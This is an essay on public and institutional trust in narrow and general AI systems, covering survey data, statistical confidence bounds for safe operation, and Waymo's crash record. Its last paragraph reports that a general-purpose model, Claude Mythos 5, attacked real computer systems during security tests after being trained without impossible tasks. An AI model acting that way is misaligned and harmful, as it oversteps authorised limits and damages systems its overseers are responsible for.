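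In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults that February and March. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Prior experience predicted comfort better than any demographic characteristic.

High comfort among people who have ridden in driverless cars doesn't show that one ride wins most people over, or that the cars gain trust very quickly per user, because people who are already comfortable are more likely to choose to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 7% of adults had ridden, and 72% of those were comfortable, which is about 5% of all adults. About 25% of all adults were comfortable, so roughly one in five comfortable adults had ridden, compared with one in 38 of the rest.

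If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people must have been about eight times as likely as others to try it. That difference is large but not implausible, since people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 or over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Riding probably does reassure some people, but these surveys cannot show how many. Researchers could find out by offering free rides to a random half of a group and surveying everyone afterwards.

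Only 7% of adults have ridden in a driverless car, so even if riding caused the entire gap of 51 percentage points, it would have shifted public opinion by only about 3.6 points (0.07 × 51). Driverless cars might therefore win riders' trust quickly while trust among the wider public grows slowly. Expanding the service could let more people ride, but regulators and city governments may hesitate to allow that while most residents say they would be uncomfortable.

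### Chatbots: more use, but little trust

General chatbots have spread much faster. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In August 2024, 33% had ever used one. The earlier figure included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the real growth was probably somewhat larger.

Confidence in the companies did not rise as use grew. In both years, 8% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had not too much or none. In 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 16% expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive.

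In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept rising (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*). A Gallup survey from the same year found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains.

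People have reasons to use a chatbot they don't fully trust. Trying one costs little or nothing, and users can ignore a bad answer, unlike passengers in a driverless car that makes a bad turn. But many people also use chatbots where mistakes could hurt them. In the 2026 survey, 42% of chatbot users, or 20% of all adults, sometimes asked for medical advice.

Advocates of narrow systems can argue that the public became more worried about AI because general systems came first. The timing gives them some support. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed close to that level since, and was 52% again in June 2026, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Polls about "AI" also largely measure opinions of general systems.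 When asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of respondents named chatbots, 1% named something medical and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars.

However, nobody knows what opinion would have been if developers had released only narrow systems. Concern could have risen for other reasons, such as news reports about job losses. Driverless cars are not obviously trusted more than chatbots. Only 7% of adults were extremely or very comfortable riding in one, although that question is about personal safety and the other survey questions are about society. The data show that general systems won users faster, but they cannot show that narrow systems would have won more trust in the same time.

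### Regulators and hospitals

Institutions give narrow systems a clearer advantage, at least in formal approvals. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. It authorized the earliest of these in 1995. As of November 2024, it had not authorized any device based on a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots.

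The FDA's approval process explains much of this difference. A company applies for approval of a device for a stated use, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans. Most makers of AI devices show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new mammogram reader can be compared with earlier ones, but no earlier device answers every medical question. If the FDA did approve a product built on a general-purpose model, it would do so only for particular uses.

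A general chatbot can reach patients without regulatory approval if its maker does not market it for diagnosis or treatment. The number of approvals therefore reflects which products regulators know how to assess and which ones companies chose to submit. It does not show that regulators examined equally good evidence about narrow and general systems and found the narrow ones more convincing.

Approval doesn't prove that the evidence was strong either, because showing that a device is equivalent to an older one usually takes much less than a trial like the Swedish one. Hospitals can be even less demanding when they buy software, as they were with Epic's sepsis program. Institutions may sometimes have come to trust narrow systems quickly because they asked for too little evidence.

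Use, trust and approval can also come in a different order. Regulators approved many medical devices before hospitals began using them, often without patients knowing. Millions of people, however, began using chatbots before any regulator had approved them for medicine. According to Pew Research Center, 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for some tasks at work, but this does not show that their employers have checked the chatbots or even know about them.

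### Distrust of companies and governments

People may mainly distrust the organizations behind AI, in which case making the systems narrower would not help much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued along these lines in a post on X on August 15, 2026 (main passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). He called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and always suspect these institutions of planning some new way to take advantage of them.

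Amodei does not think marketing will help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of the industry is that it has failed to deliver the benefits it promised. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Anthropic is doing more work in biology and medicine in the hope of producing such results.

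His own company's survey supports the first part of his argument. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The question was about who should make decisions, so someone could distrust Anthropic as a decision-maker and still trust Claude to check a spreadsheet.

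A little evidence suggests that distrust of a company extends to its products. In the voice-assistant experiment, people who had more trust in the firm behind the health tool also had more trust in the tool. This is only suggestive, since it is a simple correlation among 40 participants, but any such effect would apply to a narrow system as much as to a general one.

Other evidence suggests that people also worry about the systems themselves, not only the companies that make them. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason in their own words. Only 2% cited a general distrust of tech companies. Far more said that AI would weaken human abilities and connections (27%), harm the accuracy of information (18%) or escape human control (17%). Distrust of companies may have influenced some of these answers.

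People gave more mixed reasons in 2026 for not using chatbots. Among non-users, 54% said that concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, and 45% said the same of not trusting chatbots to give accurate information. A narrow system that passed an accuracy test could address the second concern, but it would not address the first unless its owner also handled personal data differently.

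Experience with AI does not seem to reduce people's demand for oversight. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the general public. Batur and Pendyala found the same with driverless cars, where riders were just as likely as non-riders to want community oversight and a way to take manual control. Advocates of narrow systems should therefore not expect a good experience to persuade people that regulation is unnecessary.

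Amodei's solution is harder to test because it predicts benefits that have not arrived. It fits people's hopes, since 48% of respondents in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. But it supports narrow systems only if those systems produce the cures, and Anthropic hopes to produce them with the help of general models. If Anthropic succeeds, general systems could win trust the way advocates of narrow systems had planned to.

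Gioino thinks Amodei's frequent warnings are part of the problem. She compares him with the airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it made passengers think of crashes. If she is right, publicizing the safety tests of a narrow system could also frighten people. But the airlines kept their safety briefings, so her example supports being careful with publicity rather than doing less testing.

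If people mainly distrust companies and governments, they may care more about who tested a system than about how narrow it is. Independent experts received nearly three times as much trust as AI companies in Anthropic's survey. Even if AI helped cure cancer, people would still have to believe that AI had made the difference, and many would not take an AI company's word for it.

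## How a record of safe operation justifies the next stage

Even an expert everyone trusts has to decide how much safe operation is enough. Suppose a company has run ten driverless taxis for six months without a serious accident and now wants to run a hundred. The clean record counts in its favor, but the ten cars may have been lucky, and a hundred cars will have ten times as many chances to go wrong. Statisticians can work out whether the record supports an expansion of that size. The answer depends mainly on how large the expansion is compared with the record and how much confidence people could justify before the first car went out.

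### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system completes n trials, such as trips or mammograms, without failing. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they do not reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

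Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The same rule gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given limit. The FAA's limit for three-hour flights is about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, so an airline with no shutdowns would need about 150,000 engine hours to support it.

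*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true failure rate were above this bound of 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easily confused with a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. Calculating the probability that the system is safe also requires a judgement of how likely it was to be safe before the trials began.

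### Why 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Setting 3/n equal to that rate, where n is the number of miles driven without a death, gives n = 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

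A car exactly as safe as the average driver would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about 26% of the time. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the required total rises to roughly 435 million miles.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, answers Derek Jones, who thought it silly to assume only 100 cars. His objection concerned a more demanding target of 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would reach it in 14 years. At that rate, they would drive 275 million miles in about five months.

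Jones's arithmetic is right, but a regulator would have to let 100,000 cars onto the road before it had the evidence. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, not whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe. He compared the problem to approving a new airliner. The FAA can see that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but it has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

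Evidence from before the road tests can reduce the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, for example because engineers have thoroughly checked a simple emergency braking system. For the other 10%, they assume the worst case, a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver and therefore hard to detect. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favor and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(0.0000000108n), so reaching 19 to 1 takes about 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million, more than the 3/n rule requires.

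### The confidence horizon

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how likely a system is to get through a limited amount of further operation without a mishap. This is a more modest goal than proving a lifetime accident rate. A regulator deciding whether to allow one more year of driving could use the figure directly.

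Bishop and colleagues start with P, the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault. A system without such a fault never causes a mishap, however long it runs. The method leaves out mechanical breakdowns and other drivers' recklessness. The system has a fault with probability 1 − P, but nobody knows how often that fault will cause a mishap. Bishop and colleagues assume whatever frequency makes the forecast worst, rather than guessing at a range of likely frequencies as many statisticians would, so that nobody can make the system look safer with a convenient guess.

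Let x be the chance that a faulty system survives the past period without a mishap, and suppose the next period involves k times as much operation. The chance that it survives both periods is x^(k+1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a system with a clean record gets through the next period is

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of a clean record through both periods. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the formula becomes (0.9 + 0.1x⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

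| Chance that a faulty system survives the past period (x) | Chance of no mishap in the next period |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% |
| 0.50 | 94.9% |
| 0.69 | 94.0% |
| 0.90 | 96.3% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% |

The forecast is good at both ends of the table. If x is low, a faulty system would probably have had a mishap by now, so a clean record makes a fault unlikely. If x is close to 1, the fault causes mishaps so rarely that the next period will probably pass without one too. The forecast is worst in between, where setting the derivative to zero gives x⁵(0.54 + 0.05x) = 0.09, so x is about 0.69. Such a fault has a 69% chance of staying hidden during the past period but an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next one, which is five times as long. After the clean record, the probability that the system has this fault is 0.069/0.969, or about 7%. Multiplying that by 84% gives a 6% chance of a mishap,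 so the assessor can be at least 94% confident that there will be none. A mixture of different fault frequencies cannot make the forecast worse, because it gives a weighted average of values from the formula.

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which past safe operation supports a chosen level of confidence. In this example, it is five times the past operation at 94% confidence. For 95%, P would have to be about 0.92. Only the ratio matters, so two clean months support the next ten. If a mine operates the same trucks for 30 years, five clean years support 94% confidence in the other 25.

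Choosing P is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, then reducing it somewhat in case those records are unreliable. Careful development alone does not justify a value near 1. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

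### What happens when the fleet grows

A horizon of five times past operation means five times as much calendar time only if the number of vehicles stays the same. Suppose instead that a factory adds r vehicles a year and that each one starts work immediately. After t years, the fleet has accumulated rt²/2 vehicle-years of operation, because the later vehicles have had less time on the road. If the horizon is h more years, total operation by then will be r(t + h)²/2, which must equal k + 1 times the operation so far:

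(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5, this gives h ≈ 1.45t. After one clean year, the company can be confident about roughly the next year and a half, compared with five years for a fixed fleet. The rate of production doesn't matter as long as it is constant.

A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. With steady production, five clean years give a horizon of about 7.2 years. If the company then quadruples production, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes about three more clean years to recover. The drop can be much larger at the end of a pilot. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. Just before the expansion, the horizon is ten years of operation for those five vehicles. The growing fleet will reach the same total operation in about ten months. If the company instead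 adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

A regulator could therefore limit a fleet's growth instead of only approving or rejecting it. For example, it could require that the fleet always be at least a year away from outgrowing the evidence for its safety, which would leave time to investigate a problem.

### Why a hundredfold jump rests on prior belief

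The table shows the value of P that an assessor needs for a given step, according to Bishop and colleagues.

| Next period as a multiple of past operation (k) | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
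| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

For a hundredfold step, P is almost the same as the confidence the assessor wants to end up with. To be 95% sure that the next stage will pass safely, an assessor has to be about 95% sure, before the system has operated, that it has no dangerous fault. The clean record adds almost nothing, because many faults are rare enough to stay hidden for one period but common enough to appear in the next hundred. At the other end of the table, an assessor who starts out only 50% sure that the system has no dangerous fault can still be 95% confident, after a clean record, that a further period 20% as long will pass safely.

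Software companies can very easily make hundredfold jumps in use. Suppose a company installs an update on 1% of its users' devices, sees no mishap for a week, and then sends it to everyone. The update gets 100 times as much use in the second week as in the first. To have 95% confidence that the second week will pass without a mishap, the company needs about 95% confidence in the update before the trial starts. If it skips the trial, it has no past operation to draw on, and its confidence can only be P, its prior confidence in the update.

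The company could instead double the number of users every week. The second week would have twice as much use as the first, so P would need to be about 0.88. After that, each week's use would be only slightly more than all the use before it, and the required P would fall toward 0.82. The update would reach everyone in the eighth week, six weeks later than with a single jump. This works only if a week is long enough for mishaps to happen and be reported to the company. The rollout would also take longer if the company changed the update along the way, because the earlier record would be about different software.

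Expanding in small steps lets the company stop after the first mishap, when fewer people depend on the system, but it does not remove faults. Suppose P is 0.5 and the company increases total operation by 20% ten times in a row. Before each step, it can be 95% confident that the step will pass without a mishap, but the worst-case chance of a mishap over all ten steps is about 35%, the same as if it had covered all that operation in one step.

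### A truck in a mine and a car for everybody

Bishop and colleagues compare two extreme types of driverless vehicle. One does a well-understood job in a protected place, such as a heavy truck in a mine or a moving crane in a factory. The other is a car that drives anywhere on public roads and is sold to millions of people.

For the mine truck, a high P can be realistic. Its software may be complicated, but a separate safety system can detect obstacles and brake if the truck approaches them too quickly, and that system may be simple enough for engineers to check very thoroughly. The mine can also keep strangers out and avoid changing the software. In a simulated history of such a fleet, with P at 0.92, the company reaches 95% confidence in all remaining operation early in the fleet's life.

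Nobody can claim a high probability that the mass-market car has no dangerous faults, because traffic creates situations too complex for a simple braking rule and customers won't buy a car that stops whenever it is unsure. Bishop and colleagues therefore replace "no fault" with "a mishap rate so low that it hardly matters over the period in question". In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence that a road test will pass without a mishap. Their table then gives k = 3. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After three months without a mishap, it would have 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough to support three times as much further driving, which is 39 vehicle-months, or about four months with nine cars.

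This substitute works only for a limited time. If each test car drives 10,000 kilometers a month, the assumed accident rate adds only about one percentage point of risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, but the risk keeps growing with distance. The forecast can also never be better than the rate the assessor assumed at the start. If that rate was one mishap per 1,000 trips, even a billion trips without a mishap would not lower it. The manufacturer would need other evidence, such as more simulations or design checks, to justify a lower rate.

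Both vehicles are narrow systems, and the difference between them comes from the operating domain, so a single task does not by itself give a system a long confidence horizon. It does help, because it is easier to verify, which can justify a higher P. The developer of a general-purpose model could still expand its use in small steps, as the bottom rows of the table allow, but would first have to define a mishap that is serious, recognizable and rare enough not to have happened yet.

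In the simplest version of this method, a single mishap removes all confidence in the system, because it shows that the system has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If a manufacturer claims less than one serious accident per 100 million kilometers and its cars have one in the first 100,000 kilometers, people should be alarmed. But mass-market cars will eventually have accidents even if they are acceptably safe. If the acceptable rate is one accident per 100 million kilometers, a fleet with that rate has about a 10% chance of at least one accident in its first 10 million.

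An assessor can use other methods after an accident, but a pessimistic assessor may need a very large amount of new evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a car's fatality rate is below 4.1 per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. By their formula, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in a much safer car needs about 186 million miles without a death to support the claim. If there has been one death, she needs about 3.9 billion miles in total. This is because the worst-case assumption now works against the company. If the car had been as safe as possible, a death would have been almost impossible, so the death strongly suggests that it was not a good car.

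### Waymo's expansion

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024 and later Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This total and the yearly mileage in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) together show how large each step was compared with the record before it.

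| Period | Driverless miles before | Driverless miles during | Ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4 million | 0.5 million | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 0.9 million | 9.1 million | 10 |
| 2024 | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | 50 million | 221 million | 4.4 |

These are moderate steps. To be 95% confident of getting through 2023 without a particular kind of mishap, such as a fatal crash, an assessor would have needed a P of about 0.93. For 2024, slightly more than 0.9 would have been enough. P here would have to be the probability that fatal crashes are extremely rare, since the cars clearly had faults. CBT News mentions a string of recent recalls.

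The steps within each new city were much larger. Waymo's cars drove 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 2.46 million the next year, 35 times as many. In Los Angeles, they drove 140,000 miles in 2023 and about 5 million in 2024, 36 times as many. In Austin, they drove 555,000 miles in 2024 and about 20.5 million over the next year and a half, 37 times as many. To reach 95% confidence for a step that large, an assessor who used only the local record would need a P of about 0.94, so that record would have contributed very little. Most of the justification for expanding in each new city had to come from other evidence, including the assumption that safe driving in Phoenix was evidence of safe driving in Austin.

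Waymo says it uses simulations and other tests to decide whether each software release is safe enough to deploy, and later checks that process against the crash record. In the calculation, the tests are supposed to provide P, and the miles driven show whether that much confidence in the tests was justified.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Once self-driving cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, researchers can count crashes and compare the rate with that of human drivers, rather than rely on a complete absence of accidents. Waymo publishes such a comparison for ordinary streets, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

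| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three is a small number, but the difference is too large to be due to chance, because three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, still far below 58. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the severity, so a few may be missing.

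Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't prove that its cars cause fewer deaths, even though the total is close to the 275 million that the 3/n rule requires. The rule applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It also compares its cars with drivers in the same areas, because crash rates vary too much between places for a national average to be a fair benchmark.

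Quartz, summarizing a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes two criticisms of this record. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it helped carry out.

### The independent study and the Austin exception

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, addressed the second criticism in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must submit to the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often do not report real crashes, so a simple count would have unfairly made driverless cars look worse. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that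 159 crashes met that standard or might have met it.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study used Waymo's own mileage figures, so it was not fully independent of the company, but the researchers chose the method and judged the crashes.

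Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was slightly higher, at 3.60 crashes per million miles compared with 3.48 for human drivers. The paper puts the difference at 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts it at 4%.

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same 555,000 miles, so one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate about 48% below theirs instead of slightly above it. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate between about one-eighth and nearly four times the human rate. The result is therefore not evidence that Waymo's cars drove either well or badly in Austin. At the end of 2024, someone who expected them to be safe there had to rely on the record from other cities.

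Later data support that expectation. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the institute's study. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there and no crash with a serious injury. These figures come from the company and cover different types of crash, so they are not directly comparable with the institute's result. But they are based on enough driving that a crash rate as high as human drivers' is very unlikely.

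Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in their data, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. For 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million, so Waymo's true rate could still have been more than twice the human rate. Less severe crashes were common enough to compare, so counting them gave a clear answer much sooner.

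The study has weaknesses that affect the size of the result. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported requires judgment. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This exaggerates Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but not in crashes overall. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not drive. Even so, the two comparisons used different methods and both found far fewer crashes for Waymo.

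If Waymo's cars really are this much safer, slow expansion also does harm, because people keep driving in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND study that modeled the choice between deploying cars that are only slightly safer than humans and waiting years for much better ones. In the model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. This is a good argument for expanding a service once a record like Waymo's exists. It is less useful at the start, when nobody knows whether the cars are slightly safer or slightly more dangerous.

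### What the calculations assume

The 3/n rule and the confidence horizon both assume that each trip or mile is independent and has the same chance of a mishap. But mishaps can come in groups. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a city, a thousand cars with the same software may make the same mistake within minutes. A million miles without a power cut would be much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials. Bishop and colleagues think that independence is an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare, but they warn that the past trips must resemble the future ones. A company cannot use a summer of driving to predict safety in winter, or a single test car to sample every region where a large fleet will operate.

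The system must also stay the same, or change only in ways that do not make it less safe. Mine operators can avoid updates, but companies that sell cars to the public change their software often. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few miles per release for a useful comparison. The total therefore describes the company's cars over several years rather than the release on the road today. A serious fault in the newest version would barely affect the average until that version had driven many millions of miles.

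Conditions change when a service expands. Waymo built its safety record in cities that get hardly any snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

Finally, the record must be complete. One concealed mishap can invalidate a strong case, so a company has the most reason to hide a mishap when its record is otherwise clean. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The federal road safety agency later took action against Cruise for not fully reporting the crash. The record must also show how much the system was used. US companies must report crashes but not miles, and among the companies in the study only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate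 a crash rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful as a best case. If a company's record would not justify the next stage even if trips were independent, the software unchanged and the reports complete, it does not justify that stage in practice. Regulators can make some of the assumptions more realistic. Before approving the next expansion, they could require every operator to report its miles each month by city and software version, along with its crashes.

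## Whether evidence about narrow systems says anything about general ones

The calculations for driverless cars assume that the cars and their surroundings stay much the same. The first half of premise 4 is a much stronger claim, that evidence from narrow systems, such as mammogram readers, also supports conclusions about general ones. Moving from narrow to general systems is a very large change to judge all at once, so it helps to start with a small change, work out how much of the evidence still applies, and then consider larger ones.

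### The same car in a new season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter without a failure and is about to start its first spring and summer. The car and the streets are the same, but rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic will occur in different proportions. In practice, assessors often count either all of the old record, which can make them overconfident, or none of it, which wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

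The paper's method counts part of it. It treats driving as a series of scenarios, meaning short sequences of events on the road. X_A is the unknown chance that the car fails in a randomly chosen winter scenario, and X_B is the same chance for summer. Before looking at the driving record, the assessor states three beliefs:

- With probability θ, X_A is no higher than some small number ε.
- With the same probability θ, X_B is no higher than ε.
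- With probability φ, X_B is no higher than X_A.

The last belief is the "no worse than before" assumption, and φ is how sure the assessor is of it. Many sets of more detailed beliefs would fit these three statements. The method updates each set on the driving record and gives the lowest resulting confidence.

In the paper's example, the assessor is 80% sure beforehand that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season. She wants to know how confident she can be that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. She sets φ at 0.9 because adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

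Further winter driving adds less and less confidence about summer, as a simplified calculation shows. The assessor starts with a 20% doubt about summer. Part of that doubt concerns faults that would cause trouble in both seasons, and a long clean winter makes those unlikely. The rest concerns faults that winter driving cannot reveal because they would appear only in summer, such as a sensor that fails in extreme heat. With φ at 0.9, a cautious assessor has to assume that summer-only faults account for half of her doubt (10 percentage points out of 20). Until the car had driven in summer, even an endless clean winter could then raise her confidence about summer only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

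The calculation works for other changes too. If s is the share of the doubt that only evidence from the new conditions could settle, the old record can raise confidence from 80% to at most 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2s).

| Share of the doubt that only the new conditions could settle (s) | Highest confidence the old record can support |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% |

### A new city

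The assessor has a good reason for her φ because someone can count how often adverse scenarios occur in each season. Suppose the car fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then about 15 per 100,000 scenarios in winter and about a third lower in summer, at 10 per 100,000. The calculation works because the car's chance of failing in each kind of scenario stays the same and only the mix of scenarios changes between seasons.

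A new city may have kinds of scenarios that the old one lacked, such as trams or heavy snow. The assessor has no failure rate for these, so she cannot do the sum. She can still justify a fairly high φ if traffic and weather data show that most of the driving will be familiar, and if the company keeps its cars off the road when it snows. In their study of operational testing, Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a vehicle in a new environment, where the assessor must state what she knows about how the old and new failure rates are related.

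An assessor also needs a detailed record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets a car carry on or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, an assessor cannot tell which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They describe a fuller log that records the driving conditions and software version for each of the monitor's decisions. A company that kept this fuller log in Phoenix could work out which parts of its record apply to a snowier or busier city.

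### A new version

After a software update, the car may fail at a different rate even in familiar scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. A developer can give some support to the claim that the new version is no worse by running both versions on the same recorded scenarios, or by leaving a simple emergency brake unchanged. But developers can easily get this judgement wrong, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, a general-purpose model.

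Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Training for the second left these tasks out and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. After Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the impossible tasks had been a mistake.

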